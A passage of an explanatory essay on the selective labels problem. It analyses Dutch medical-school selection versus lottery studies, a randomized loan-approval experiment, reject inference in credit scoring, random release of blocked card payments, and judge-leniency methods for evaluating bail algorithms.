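| Rejected after the tests, then lottery | 57 | 50.9% | 78.9% | 3.5% |
| Rejected on the portfolio, then lottery | 169 | 57.4% | 80.5% | 8.3% |
| Withdrew from selection, then lottery | 42 | 42.9% | 71.4% | 16.7% |
| Entered the lottery only | 366 | 51.6% | 74.3% | 9.3% |

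In the study by Vos and colleagues, 50.9% of the 57 students whom the school had rejected after the tests, but who were admitted by lottery, finished in three years. That was 13 percentage points fewer than among the selected students. The 95% interval around the gap runs from roughly zero to 27 points, because the rejected group was too small for the study to reliably detect anything but a very large difference. The data are compatible with a selection procedure that does nothing and with one that is very good, so they don't support Vos and colleagues' firm conclusion that selected students did not outperform rejected ones.

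The gap also counts as "not significant" only because of a correction for multiple comparisons. After adjusting for grades, age and gender, the estimated odds of finishing on time for students rejected after the tests were half those of selected students, with an interval for the ratio from 0.28 to 0.90. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ, was 0.02. Most researchers would call that significant because it is below the usual limit of 0.05. But Vos and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which lowers the limit because making several comparisons increases the risk of finding a gap by chance. For the four comparisons with selected students, the p-value must be below 0.0125 for the strongest result and below 0.0167 for the next, so 0.02 is slightly too high.

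The 366 students who had entered only the lottery had a completion rate of 51.6%, almost the same as that of the 57. Vos and colleagues reported that this rate was significantly worse than the selected students' rate. The difference was statistically significant because the group was larger.

Pooling all the students the school rejected, at either point, is a fairer test of its judgement. Of those 226 students, 126 (55.8%) finished in three years, a rate about 8 percentage points below that of the selected group. The interval for this difference, from about 0.5 to 16 points, barely excludes zero. This calculation leaves out the adjustments for grades, age and gender.

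On other outcomes at VU Amsterdam, the selected and rejected students look much more alike. After four years, the rejected groups had nearly caught up. Of the 57 students rejected after the tests, only two dropped out, and 46% had passed everything by the end of the first year, against 40% of the selected students. Students may also take longer for reasons unrelated to ability, such as running a student organisation.

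The two schools' results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Maastricht students whom the school had rejected were also more likely to need extra time for the degree, 25.5% against 19.2%, and that difference too fell just short of significance. Most of the selected students' advantage at Maastricht was in exam marks and practical skills, which Vos and colleagues did not examine. Schreurs and colleagues also made no correction for testing 30 measures. With the correction used in Amsterdam, only the gap in top marks in the third-year practical exam would have remained significant. Under the looser Maastricht standard, the Amsterdam researchers would have reported that students rejected after the tests did significantly worse.

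### The students who never tried for selection

Until researchers separated the lottery students into groups, they usually compared selected students with everyone admitted by lottery. The lottery students included both people the school had rejected and people who had never applied for its selection, and those who had never applied tend to do worse. Researchers call this the participation effect, meaning that applicants who take part in a demanding voluntary procedure later do better than those who don't, whether or not the school accepts them. The selection effect is the difference between the participants the school accepted and those it rejected.

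Schripsema, van Trigt and colleagues (2017), in *Participation and selection effects of a voluntary selection process*, studied two intakes at Rotterdam and VU Amsterdam and compared them with earlier results from Groningen. At Groningen and Rotterdam, students who had taken part in selection did better on written tests than those who had not. At VU Amsterdam, students the school had selected did better on the tests than rejected students admitted by lottery. On course credits, participants did better than non-participants at all three schools, but selected students did better than rejected ones only at Groningen. The VU Amsterdam test results are a further reason to doubt that the school's rejected students were as good as the ones it chose.

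*Lessons learned from 15 years of non-grades-based selection for medical school* (Stegers-Jager, 2017), a review of the Dutch research, gives several possible explanations for why taking part in selection might matter. Rotterdam asked for a substantial record of activities outside school, so people without one may have decided not to take part. Participants may also want to be doctors more, although a study across several schools did not find the expected difference in motivation. They do score higher on conscientiousness, which fits the amount of work the procedures required. Results for the 42 students at VU Amsterdam who signed up for selection and then withdrew are consistent with this. They were the least likely to finish on time, and only 21% had passed everything after one year, though a group this small can give misleading results.

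Researchers at Erasmus MC, the medical school in Rotterdam, measured how much of the advantage came from taking part in selection. In the intakes of 2001 to 2004, 6.2% of the 389 selected students dropped out within two years, against 14.9% of the 938 lottery students. Of the lottery students, 652 had not taken part in selection, 161 had been rejected on their extracurricular record and 125 had been rejected after the school's tests. In all, the school had rejected 771 applicants on their record and 304 after the tests, so the researchers counted each of the 161 students about 4.8 times and each of the 125 about 2.4 times to represent everyone rejected.

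That gives an estimate for everyone who took part in the selection, including those who never got in anywhere. If the school had admitted all of them, about 11.2% would have dropped out, compared with 15.6% of those who entered only the lottery. The gap between selected and lottery-only students was 9.4 points, of which 4.4 came from differences between those who took part and those who didn't, and 5.0 from the school's choice among those who took part. Stegers-Jager concludes from the Dutch and Danish evidence that taking part matters more than being accepted, but in these figures the two matter about equally. The researchers also did not find the 4.4-point difference statistically significant, although the review describes it as significant.

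The weighting also assumes that the 161 and the 125 are random samples of the people the school rejected, which may not be true. Of those rejected after the tests, 41% got into Rotterdam through the lottery, compared with only 21% of those rejected on their record. A lottery that did not depend on the school's verdict would not produce such a difference unless the groups differed in some other way. Grades do not explain it, since the students who got in from each group had similar ones. Perhaps people who had spent four days sitting tests in Rotterdam were more determined to study there and listed it first. If so, both samples consist partly of people who especially wanted to come, and they may be more committed than the rejected applicants they represent.

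### Which students to compare with

At VU Amsterdam, the estimated advantage of selected students in finishing on time ranges from 7 to 21 points, depending on the comparison group. It is 7 points over students rejected on their portfolios, 13 over those rejected after the tests, 13 over those who entered only the lottery, and 21 over those who withdrew. To test whether the school judged its applicants well, a researcher should use the rejected participants from both rounds, weighted by their chances in the lottery, because the school had nothing to judge for students who entered only the lottery.

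A school deciding whether to replace its lottery with selection needs to compare selected students with students drawn by lottery from all applicants. None of these groups quite provides that comparison, because the lottery students were drawn only from the applicants left after selection. If selection works at all, those applicants are weaker on average than the full pool, so comparing selected students with lottery students makes selection look better than it is.

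The participation effect would also change if the lottery disappeared. Vos and colleagues suggest that people likely to fall behind avoided selection because the lottery was less demanding. Once selection is the only route, those people must either join the participants or give up medicine. The effort of applying may still deter some of them, but the difference between the two groups in the mixed system does not show how many.

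### What the schools selected on

The lottery students also made it possible to compare selection methods. Rotterdam normally used extracurricular activities to decide who could take its tests, but it selected 102 students on their activities alone in 2008 and 92 on their test results alone in 2009. *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students* (Lucieer, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2015) compared both groups with 356 lottery students from the same two years.

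Students chosen by the tests dropped out less often than lottery students (11% against 21%) and had earned more credits after a year. Students chosen for their activities dropped out about as often as the lottery students. The groups did not differ significantly in first-year grades, in passing the third-year practical exam or in finishing on time. The groups were small, and the lottery students again included both rejected applicants and people who had entered only the lottery.

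This result counts against the participation effect, since the 102 had gone through a selection procedure and, contrary to what Lucieer and colleagues expected, it did not protect them. One explanation they offer is that applicants had learned what the school wanted. When Rotterdam began selecting, voluntary work may have shown drive. A few years later, some applicants were presumably collecting activities because the school counted them. A test of a selection rule can therefore go out of date as applicants adapt to the rule.

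For the earlier intakes, the Rotterdam researchers had found that extracurricular activities predicted performance only later in the degree. Selected students earned slightly higher marks than students admitted by lottery in their first five clerkships, the periods of training on hospital wards, averaging 7.95 against 7.84. Nearly all of that advantage was associated with the extracurricular round and hardly any with the tests. The supervisors who gave the marks did not know how students had been admitted. However, over a third of the selected students had not yet finished five clerkships when the researchers collected the marks, and some had postponed them for a PhD. The tests and the extracurricular round thus seem to have predicted different things, and a researcher who had looked only at dropout would have advised abolishing the extracurricular round.

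### How much selection is worth

Even if selection works, it can add little where nearly everyone would succeed without it. Dutch applicants have already completed the most academic stream of secondary school, with biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* (Wouters, Croiset and colleagues, 2018) reports a calculation based on the Taylor–Russell model, a standard way to estimate a success rate from the validity of a selection procedure, the share of people who would succeed without selection and the share of applicants accepted. With about 80% succeeding anyway and about 60% accepted, selection raised the success rate from 81.3% to 83.1%.

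That is about six more successful students a year at each school, out of roughly 350. It corresponds to a validity of only about 0.1, if ability and selection scores follow bell curves as the model assumes. Even a much better procedure could add only a limited number of successes, since fewer than one student in five was failing. *Effects of medical school selection on student motivation*, a report on a doctoral thesis, makes the related point that students may score so near the top on the available measures, whether admitted by selection or lottery, that real differences between them do not show.

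A few more successful students can still pay for a selection procedure. In *Does selection pay off?* (2018), researchers at Maastricht compared the costs of selection and a lottery. Selection cost the school about €139,000 for a full intake of 286 students, or nearly €500 a place, while the lottery cost next to nothing. But with selection the school lost less income to dropouts and paid for fewer repeated courses and practical exams. This saved it almost €207,000, for a net gain of about €68,000 a year.

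Most of the benefit came from lower dropout, so the comparison group matters again. The study compared selected students with the lottery group as a whole. Schreurs and colleagues report that it found students who had entered only the lottery were 2.5 to 2.9 times as likely to drop out as selected students. The difference in dropout between selected students and those Maastricht had rejected was smaller and not significant. Some of the €207,000 therefore probably reflects who chose to take part in selection, and a school might achieve that part more cheaply by asking every applicant for some effort. The sum also covers only the school's own money, not what applicants spend on preparing, including the commercial courses that some families buy.

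Maastricht University, in *Selection predicts better performance*, goes further and says that its procedure results in better doctors. The three-year results cannot show that, because they end before the master's phase, when students work with patients. Ten Cate found no reports of a difference between selected and lottery-admitted students after graduation. He also points out that nearly all doctors then working in the Netherlands had been admitted by weighted lottery, and that Dutch health care ranks high in international comparisons. The ranking is weak evidence, since health care depends on much besides medical school admissions, but it suggests that a lottery among qualified applicants does no obvious harm.

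### The end of the lottery and its return

The national lottery ended with the intake of 2017–18, when the law required medical schools to select all their students. The schools could now consider school grades, which had not been allowed before. They also stopped receiving students they had just rejected, so there was no new evidence about rejected applicants.

In 2020 parliament voted to let schools use lotteries again, and the change took effect in 2023. The government's reason was concern about the lack of diversity among students. In 2025 Groningen became the first medical school to return to a lottery. By 2026, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?*, three of the eight medical programmes had moved entirely to a lottery: Groningen, the University of Amsterdam and Radboud University in Nijmegen. Radboud asks applicants to read about the profession and the course first.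 Utrecht filled 80% of its places (238) by lottery and selected the other 59 students. Rotterdam, VU Amsterdam, Maastricht and Leiden still selected all their students.

The schools that returned to the lottery did so mainly for fairness. Marieke Schuurmans, a vice-dean at Groningen, told Erasmus Magazine that its students had been becoming more alike, partly because wealthier parents could pay for courses that prepare their children for selection. Research at Rotterdam found that selecting on a CV or on reading and numeracy tests made little difference to first-year results. A trial study test, in which applicants learn some material and sit an exam on it, did predict those results, but it put applicants with a migration background or a foreign diploma at a disadvantage.

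The new lottery gives everyone with the right diploma the same chance, whatever their grades, so researchers would no longer have to correct for the weights. But a school can't test a selection process with the lottery alone, because it has no selection scores to compare with students' results. Utrecht could repeat the old comparison if it lets the applicants it rejects enter its lottery. A school that draws all its students by lot could learn even more by giving applicants its former tests before the draw and ignoring the scores when admitting students, as the Air Forces did with their pilots in 1943.

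## Loans and card payments: approving some of what the model would refuse

Between September and November 2004, a South African lender told its staff to reconsider a random selection of the applicants they had just turned down. Its senior managers suspected that branch staff were refusing people who would have been profitable borrowers, and agreed to test this. Karlan and Zinman designed the experiment with the lender and followed the applicants for about two years, as they report in *Expanding Credit Access* (2008).

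The lender made small loans without collateral to working people on low incomes. The median loan in the experiment was $127, about 40% of the median borrower's monthly income. Nearly every first-time borrower got the same terms, with an annual rate of 200%. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand repaid 1,470 rand in four monthly instalments. A computer model screened out the worst applicants and made a recommendation on the rest, but branch staff made the final decision and refused about half of new applicants.

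For the experiment, loan officers in eight branches separated narrow refusals from clear ones. Of roughly 2,900 new applicants, they approved 1,405, firmly refused 705 for reasons such as suspected fraud or a very poor credit history, and marked the other 787 as marginal. A program then randomly selected some of the marginal applicants for approval, with a 50% chance for those with better credit scores and a 25% chance for those with worse ones. It selected 325 and left 462 rejected. The applicants did not know about the random selection.

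The 705 clear refusals had no chance of a loan, so the experiment covers only about the top half of the rejected pool. The Army Air Forces trained even the lowest-scoring men in 1943, but this lender only wanted to know whether to relax its rule a little, and the marginal candidates are the right group for that question.

### When staff do not follow the draw

The branches gave loans to only 172 of the 325 people the program had chosen (53%). Managers had told staff to follow the program, but branch managers' pay depended partly on repayment, and the lender thought it impractical to change this for the experiment. The branches also gave loans to seven of the 462 people the program had left rejected. Statisticians call such departures from the draw non-compliance.

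Karlan and Zinman compared all 325, including those who got no loan, with all 462 who stayed rejected. The draw had made these two groups alike, apart from the different chances it gave applicants with better and worse credit scores, which the analysis adjusted for. Comparing only the 172 who got loans with the 462 would have brought back the selection that the draw was meant to remove. The branches had picked those 172 from the 325, and applicants who ended up with a loan were younger and had higher incomes than the rest.

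This comparison understates the effect of a loan, because nearly half of the 325 never received one. Dividing the difference in employment by the difference in approval rates corrects for this. Six to twelve months later, people the program had chosen were 10.8 percentage points more likely to have a job. Their approval rate was 52.9%, against 1.5% for the others, so the draw changed the decision for about 51 of every 100 people chosen. Those 51 must account for the whole difference in employment. The effect on each of them is therefore 10.8 divided by 0.514, or about 21 percentage points. Karlan and Zinman give the difference in approval rates as 0.45, which would make the effect 24 points, but their counts of loans give 0.51.

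Dividing also widens the margin of error. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 4.5 to 17 points, so the interval for the effect of a loan runs from about 9 to 33. The method assumes that the draw affected people only through the loan, which is plausible because the applicants knew nothing about the draw. It also assumes that no officer refused someone because the program had said to approve. Even if both assumptions hold, the 21 points apply only to people whom the branches would lend to when asked to look again, not to the 153 whom they refused twice.

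### What happened to the borrowers

The researchers hired a survey firm without telling it about the experiment, and the firm reached 626 of the 787 households (80%). Attrition was about the same in both groups. The researchers also obtained credit records for all 787 applicants, and the effects on these records were similar for the people the survey reached and those it missed.

Households in the group chosen for approval were 5.8 percentage points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month and 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line, though the second difference could more easily be due to chance. These figures compare the groups as randomly assigned, so the effects of a loan would be about twice as large. The gain in employment is surprising for a loan at 200% a year. Everyone had a job when they applied, and Karlan and Zinman suggest that the money helped people keep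 their jobs, for example by paying for transport to work.

But the group chosen for approval did somewhat worse on a combined measure of stress and depression, although the survey got those answers from fewer than half of the households. To avoid picking favourable results from a long list, the researchers combined all the outcomes into one index, which rose by a small but statistically significant amount. After two years, credit scores were no worse in the group chosen for approval, and more people in it had a score.

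### What the loans earned

By May 2005, 71.5% of the 172 borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 whom staff had approved normally. After allowing for staff time, the lender made an average of 201 rand ($32) on each of the 172 loans and 284 rand on each ordinary loan. Staff had therefore ranked the applicants roughly correctly but set the approval threshold too high. A lender that can fund more loans should keep adding them as long as the next one makes money, even if it earns less than the average.

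The loan officers' first decisions looked worse among applicants with low credit scores. Low scorers whom the officers first rejected and then approved repaid more often than those approved straight away (75% against 69%) and earned the lender more per loan. The first group had only 85 loans, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the officers' first judgement separated good borrowers from bad ones among low scorers.

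Dividing by the difference in approval rates does not work for repayment, because someone who never got a loan has nothing to repay. The repayment rate for all 325 applicants whom staff were told to reconsider would have been 85% if the 153 refused twice had all borrowed and repaid, and 38% if none of them had repaid. The 71.5% therefore describes only the marginal applicants whom staff were willing to accept on a second look. Telling staff to reconsider the 325 applicants produced a profit of about 34,600 rand, or 107 rand for each second look, which is the figure a lender planning to issue the same instruction would want to know.

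High interest made this experiment cheap. A borrower who kept to the schedule paid back 1.47 rand for every rand lent, so the lender would have broken even if 68% of borrowers had repaid and the rest had paid nothing. A lender that earned 10% on each loan would need 91% to repay. The South African lender learned something and made money, but a bank holding company absorbed it before it could use the result to change its policy.

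### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Most lenders do not approve anyone at random. Many build their models only from accepted applicants, an approach known as "known good-bad". Others use reject inference, which means guessing how the rejected applicants would have repaid and adding the guesses to the data. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that testing a model on one population and using it on another can be highly misleading.

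The crudest form of reject inference counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. In another form, hard cutoff augmentation, the lender trains a model on the accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones and labels each of them good or bad according to the score. The lender then trains a new model on both groups. The labels for the rejected applicants come only from the first model's predictions, so the second model mostly learns to reproduce those predictions, including the wrong ones.

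Parcelling tries to allow for this. The lender sorts the rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and assumes that they would default more often than accepted applicants in the same band, say 30% instead of 20%. It then labels 30% of them as bad. This assumption can be sensible. For example, if the lender refused people with court judgments against them even though its model passed them, they are probably riskier than accepted people with the same score. But the 30% is a guess that the lender's records can't confirm.

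Testing any of these methods requires a sample of people the lender accepted regardless of its model. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls testing on such a sample the "acid test" of reject inference and notes that it is very costly. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 earlier studies of reject inference in credit scoring, only seven of which had a sample that represented all applicants.

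Several of those seven are by John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas, who obtained a lender's data with repayment records for people it would normally have rejected. In 2003 they showed that a model looks more accurate on accepted applicants than on a representative sample. In 2004 Crook and Banasik found that reweighting the accepted applicants to better resemble the whole population helps less when a lender accepts more applicants. This makes sense, because a lender that rejects few people is missing few outcomes.

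### A sample of 1,967 loans without scoring

Kozodoi and colleagues used records from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo had granted 1,967 loans without using its model. These borrowers formed a holdout group, and 66% of them defaulted, meaning they fell behind for at least three months in a row. Among the 39,579 people Monedo accepted after scoring them, 39% defaulted.

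Monedo's model was therefore useful. Kozodoi and colleagues report that it had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of those defaulted and 66% of all applicants would have, the default rate among rejected applicants would have been between 73% and 84%. However, the records do not quite fit these figures. They contain only 18,047 rejected applicants, fewer than half the number accepted. In those proportions, the rejected applicants would need a default rate above 100% to bring the average up to 66%. Either the file leaves out most of the rejections, or the holdout group came from a riskier period or market than the accepted loans.

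The researchers trained models using nine ways of correcting for the missing outcomes and compared them, on the holdout group, with a model that ignored rejected applicants. Five of the nine did worse overall than that model. The measure most relevant to a lender is the default rate among the people a model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

| Method | Default rate among those accepted |
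|---|---|
| Count all rejected applicants as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Ignore rejected applicants | 23.9% |
| Reweight accepted applicants | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' own method | 22.1% |

Their own method is more cautious than the others. It discards the rejected applicants who look least like accepted ones, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who look most like accepted ones, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the cases with the most confident predictions, adding more bad cases than good ones, and the process repeats until the results stop improving. In simulations, where the researchers knew every outcome, the method recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost because outcomes were missing. Although they were testing their own method, the researchers conclude that reject inference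 has modest potential.

The researchers' larger finding was about judging a model, which matters whenever a lender decides how many people to accept. A common measure of a credit model is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Estimates from accepted applicants alone were typically off by 0.12, about a quarter of that range. When the researchers added the rejected applicants and drew each one's outcome at random many times, using the risk an existing model assigned to that person, the typical error fell to 0.01. In the simulations, defaulters appeared to make up 1.4% of the people one model accepted but really made up 21%.

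### What the sample cost and what it improved

The holdout group cost Monedo roughly $117,000, by an estimate based on Kozodoi and colleagues' figures; they do not report the cost themselves. About 1,300 of the 1,967 borrowers defaulted, a rate of 66%. At the usual 39%, about 770 would have, so the group produced about 530 additional defaults. Elsewhere the researchers assume a loan of $375 at 17.33% interest and a lender that loses half of what a defaulter owes. On those assumptions, each additional default costs $220.

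The researchers estimate that their training method would earn a lender an extra $2.97 a loan, and that their method of evaluating models would earn an extra $29.27 a loan by helping the lender choose how many people to accept. At $2.97, Monedo would have needed about 39,000 loans to recover the cost of the sample, roughly as many as it had accepted in the data. At $29.27, it would have needed about 4,000. The larger figure is doubtful because the same analysis puts the maximum gain at 5.67 cents for each dollar lent, which is about $21 on a $375 loan. It still seems clear that better evaluation was worth several times as much as better training.

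Monedo could have used both methods without a holdout group, since neither needs the outcomes of rejected applicants. But the company needed the sample to learn which methods to trust. Without the sample, it could have adopted one of the five that made its lending worse, and tests on accepted applicants would not have revealed the mistake.

### Lending freely at first, then tightening

A lender that approves risky applicants loses money now but may use what it learns to judge later applicants. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, worked out the best way to balance the loss against the learning when only accepted applicants reveal an outcome. If all applicants look alike, the best policy is to accept them as long as their estimated success rate is above a threshold that gets stricter as outcomes arrive.

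Suppose a lender is considering a type of applicant it has never approved. A repaid loan earns $25 and a default loses $100, so the lender breaks even if 80% repay. It thinks it equally likely that 90% or 60% of these applicants would repay. Its best guess is therefore 75%, and it expects to lose $6.25 per loan. A lender that considers only the next loan will keep refusing forever, because its guess never changes.

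Suppose the lender tests 20 of them with loans and continues only if at least 16 repay. The test costs an average of $125 and gives the right answer about 95% of the time. If the applicants are the good type, each later loan earns $12.50. Averaged over both possibilities, and allowing for mistakes, the test is worth about $5.30 for each later applicant. The lender therefore gains more than $5,000 from the $125 test if 1,000 applicants are still to come, but loses money on it if it expects fewer than about two dozen.

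The threshold should tighten as evidence accumulates because early estimates are less certain. If three of the first four borrowers repay, the estimate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 95%, so a few more loans could show that the group is profitable. If 300 of the first 400 repay, the estimate is again 75%, but the plausible range is 71% to 79%, so the group almost certainly loses money and the lender should stop.

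When applicants fall into several types, Wei's policy applies the same method to each type separately. When they differ on many measures, it uses a predictive model and an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Employers who screen job applicants face the same tradeoff between learning and loss.

A lender that has tightened fully also stops learning, which is a problem if applicants change. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose first data happened to contain no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants. Its model rejected the whole group and kept doing so each time the lender retrained it. The ordinary accuracy check uses only the outcomes the lender can see, and on those the model scored 0.81 on the measure described earlier, slightly better than a model that had started from representative data.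 On all applicants, it scored 0.66 and the other model scored 0.76.

Chien and colleagues consider random approval as a remedy but object that people who get a loan by chance may be unable to repay it, and the default then damages their credit record. They also consider telling rejected applicants what they could change to win approval, which brings some of them into the data without random selection. This works best when the change, such as paying off another debt, makes repayment more likely, and works badly when it only improves the score.

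Whether random acceptance harms borrowers appears to depend on whom the lender accepts. In South Africa, marginal applicants whose applications were reconsidered were better off on average, with no damage to their credit scores. At Monedo, two-thirds of the holdout group defaulted, and many of them would presumably have been better off if refused. A lender can reduce the harm by limiting random acceptance to marginal candidates or by making the loans smaller, but it then learns less about everyone else.

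### Letting blocked payments through

Card payments raise the same problem at a much larger scale. A payment company scores each payment for the risk of fraud and blocks the riskiest. It later finds out whether cardholders disputed the payments it allowed, but it never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Michael Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018) described how the payment company Stripe dealt with this.

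In Manapat's account, the company trained a model on payments from 2013 and began blocking those that scored above 50. A year later it trained a new model in the same way on newer data, and the new model performed much worse. Fraudsters had adapted a little, but the main cause was that the first model had blocked the obvious fraud. The newer data therefore contained mostly fraud the first model had missed, and the second model had few obvious examples to learn from.

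The remedy is random acceptance, which in its simplest form lets through 5% of the payments that the filter would otherwise block. Suppose the filter flags 10,000 payments in a month, the company lets 500 of them through, and 60 of those turn out to be good. Inverse probability weighting counts each released payment as 20, so the 60 good ones represent about 1,200 of the 10,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 900 to 1,500.

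The company can use the same sample to estimate how much fraud the filter catches. The other 440 released payments were fraudulent, so they represent about 8,800 fraudulent payments that the filter flagged. If 1,100 of the payments that the filter allowed also turn out to be fraudulent, the filter caught about 89% of roughly 9,900 cases. When the company trains its next model, it gives each released payment a weight of 20 and each ordinary payment a weight of 1, so that obvious fraud appears in the data in its true proportion.

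Switching off the filter for a holdout group of 5% of all payments would provide the same information, because most payments in the group would have passed anyway and only the 500 or so that the filter had flagged would produce new outcomes. Similarly, if Monedo would have accepted 20% to 40% of its 1,967 borrowers anyway, only about 1,200 to 1,600 of those loans provided information that its normal lending could not.

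Mistaken blocks are common relative to fraud because fraud is so rare. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at around 1 in every 1,000 payments and says that the company's filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. In a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent and about 1,000 good ones would be blocked by mistake. If the fraud rate counts attempts before any blocking, about half of the blocked payments would be legitimate even if the filter caught every fraud.

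Cardholders may take weeks to notice a fraudulent charge, so in Manapat's example the company waits 60 days before treating an outcome as known. Some cardholders may never notice, and the company will then count the fraud as a good payment. The sample therefore probably overstates the number of good payments that the filter blocks.

### Unequal chances and unstable estimates

In the example, the company knowingly allows 440 frauds a month. Manapat suggested treating this as a budget, say $10,000 a month to spend on fraud to evaluate the model. Spending it evenly is wasteful because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, and the company learns little by letting it through, while a payment that scores 51 could easily be good. Stripe therefore gave payments near the threshold a better chance of release and the riskiest ones a very small chance.

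The company records each payment's score and its chance of release, which now determines the payment's weight. It can use these records to backtest any number of new models or thresholds, whereas a live trial compares only the versions the company has put into use.

Unequal chances of release can make the estimates unstable. A good payment with a chance p of release counts 1/p times if it is released and not at all otherwise. On average it counts once, as it should, but the variance is (1 − p)/p, which is 19 when p is 5%, 99 when it is 1%, and 999 when it is 0.1%. The variance of the whole estimate is the sum of (1 − p)/p over all the good payments that the filter flagged.

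Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 flagged payments are near the threshold, with 1,080 good ones among them, and the other 6,000 are much riskier, with 120 good ones. That makes 1,200 good payments in total, as before. The table compares three ways of choosing the chances of approval and gives the typical error as one standard deviation.

| Chance of release near the threshold | Chance of release for the riskiest | Frauds let through | Typical error in the estimate of 1,200 |
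|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 440 | 150 |
| 10% | 1% | 350 | 150 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 300 | 360 |

The second design results in a fifth fewer frauds than the first, with no loss of precision. The third avoids only about 50 more frauds than the second, and its error is more than twice as large. In about nine months out of ten, the third design lets through no good payment from the riskiest group, and the estimate is then usually near 1,080. In the remaining months, one good payment from that group gets through, counts as 1,000, and raises the estimate to about 2,080.

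Stripe ran into this problem when it tracked the accuracy of its filter over the previous 90 days. The figures jumped from one day to the next because of the occasional payment with a score near 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of release. Such a payment carried a weight of 10,000 and moved the whole estimate when it entered or left the 90-day window. A company can avoid this by setting a minimum chance of release or by releasing more payments overall. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) reduce the same problem in lending by pooling outcomes from every rule used so far, because applicants with little chance of approval under the current rule may have had a better chance under an earlier one.

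### How fraudsters could use the sample

A fraudster whose payment fails will often try the same card again. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of being let through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. Repeated attempts also make the statistics less reliable, because inverse probability weighting as Stripe used it treats payments as independent, and ten attempts by one thief are not. Manapat's solution was to make one random draw for a whole payment session, so that the company allows either every attempt in it or none. A thief could still start a new session, so it would be safer to make one draw for the life of the card.

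Even if each card gets only one draw, a thief with many cards can keep trying. Manapat put the price of a stolen card number at $5 to $20 and estimated that a thief who resells the goods keeps about half their value. With a flat 5% chance of release, a $400 purchase that would earn the thief $200 brings in an average of $10 per attempt, which is enough to pay for a cheap card. Larger purchases would be profitable. Giving high-scoring payments a lower chance of release removes much of this incentive, since the most blatant attempts almost never pass, but a thief who learned which payments score just above the threshold would have better odds with those.

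The business that sold the goods, rather than the cardholder, usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment, because the card system takes the money back from the business when the cardholder disputes the payment. A payment company that releases suspicious payments to test its own filter therefore risks the money of the businesses it serves, unless it covers the losses itself.

A company can also limit the damage by never releasing large payments. It would then know how often its filter wrongly blocks a $40 purchase but not a $4,000 one, where a mistake costs the seller most.

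## Bail decisions: learning from lenient judges instead of random release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail, based mainly on whether the defendant seems likely to miss court or commit another crime. Randomly releasing some of the defendants a court meant to jail would put strangers at risk. A payment company can refund sellers if it lets suspicious payments through, but a court could not undo a violent crime. A defendant kept in jail could also reasonably ask why someone just like him was released.

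Courts have run randomised trials, but they have not randomised release itself. In the Utah trial behind *Triage Score* (2026), judges received a computed risk score in some cases and not in others, then made their own decisions. Such a trial measures how the score changes decisions, but it doesn't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Instead of releasing defendants at random, researchers use differences between judges. A case usually goes to whichever judge is on duty, and in the court records used in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others just 50%. Whether a borderline defendant is released therefore depends partly on chance. Researchers can use the outcomes of people whom only lenient judges release to estimate how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

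### The contraction method

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues turned these differences into a test in their 2017 paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*. They called it contraction because it shrinks the group a lenient judge released until it is as small as a stricter judge's.

Suppose Judge A and Judge B each decide 1,000 cases that reached them by chance. Judge A releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to return to court. Judge B releases 700, of whom 105 fail to return. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk from the court records, and the court wants to know whether it would do better than Judge B without jailing more people. Judge B's cases cannot answer this, because the algorithm would release some people whom Judge B jailed. Judge A's cases can:

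1. Take the 900 defendants whom Judge A released, since the court knows how they all turned out.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Jail the riskiest 200 on paper, which leaves 700 free, as many as Judge B released.
4. Count the failures among those 700 and compare them with Judge B's 105.

If 90 of the 200 had failed to return, 90 failures remain, which is 15 fewer than Judge B had. Jailing 200 of the 900 at random would have removed only about 40 failures and left 140. The method works because the algorithm only jails people whom Judge A released, so all the outcomes it needs are known. It cannot test an algorithm that would release 950 people, because the outcomes for at least 50 of them are unknown.

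A difference of 15 failures could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 cases per judge, the 95% interval runs from about 11 more failures than Judge B to 41 fewer, and each judge would need about 3,000 cases before the interval for a gap of this size clearly excluded zero. Few judges are that lenient and also hear that many cases, so researchers often pool cases from the most lenient judges.

### What the method assumes about judges

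Contraction assumes that Judge A and Judge B saw similar defendants. A judge who works weekday mornings in a quiet borough may look lenient only because their cases are minor, so researchers compare judges who sat in the same court during the same period.

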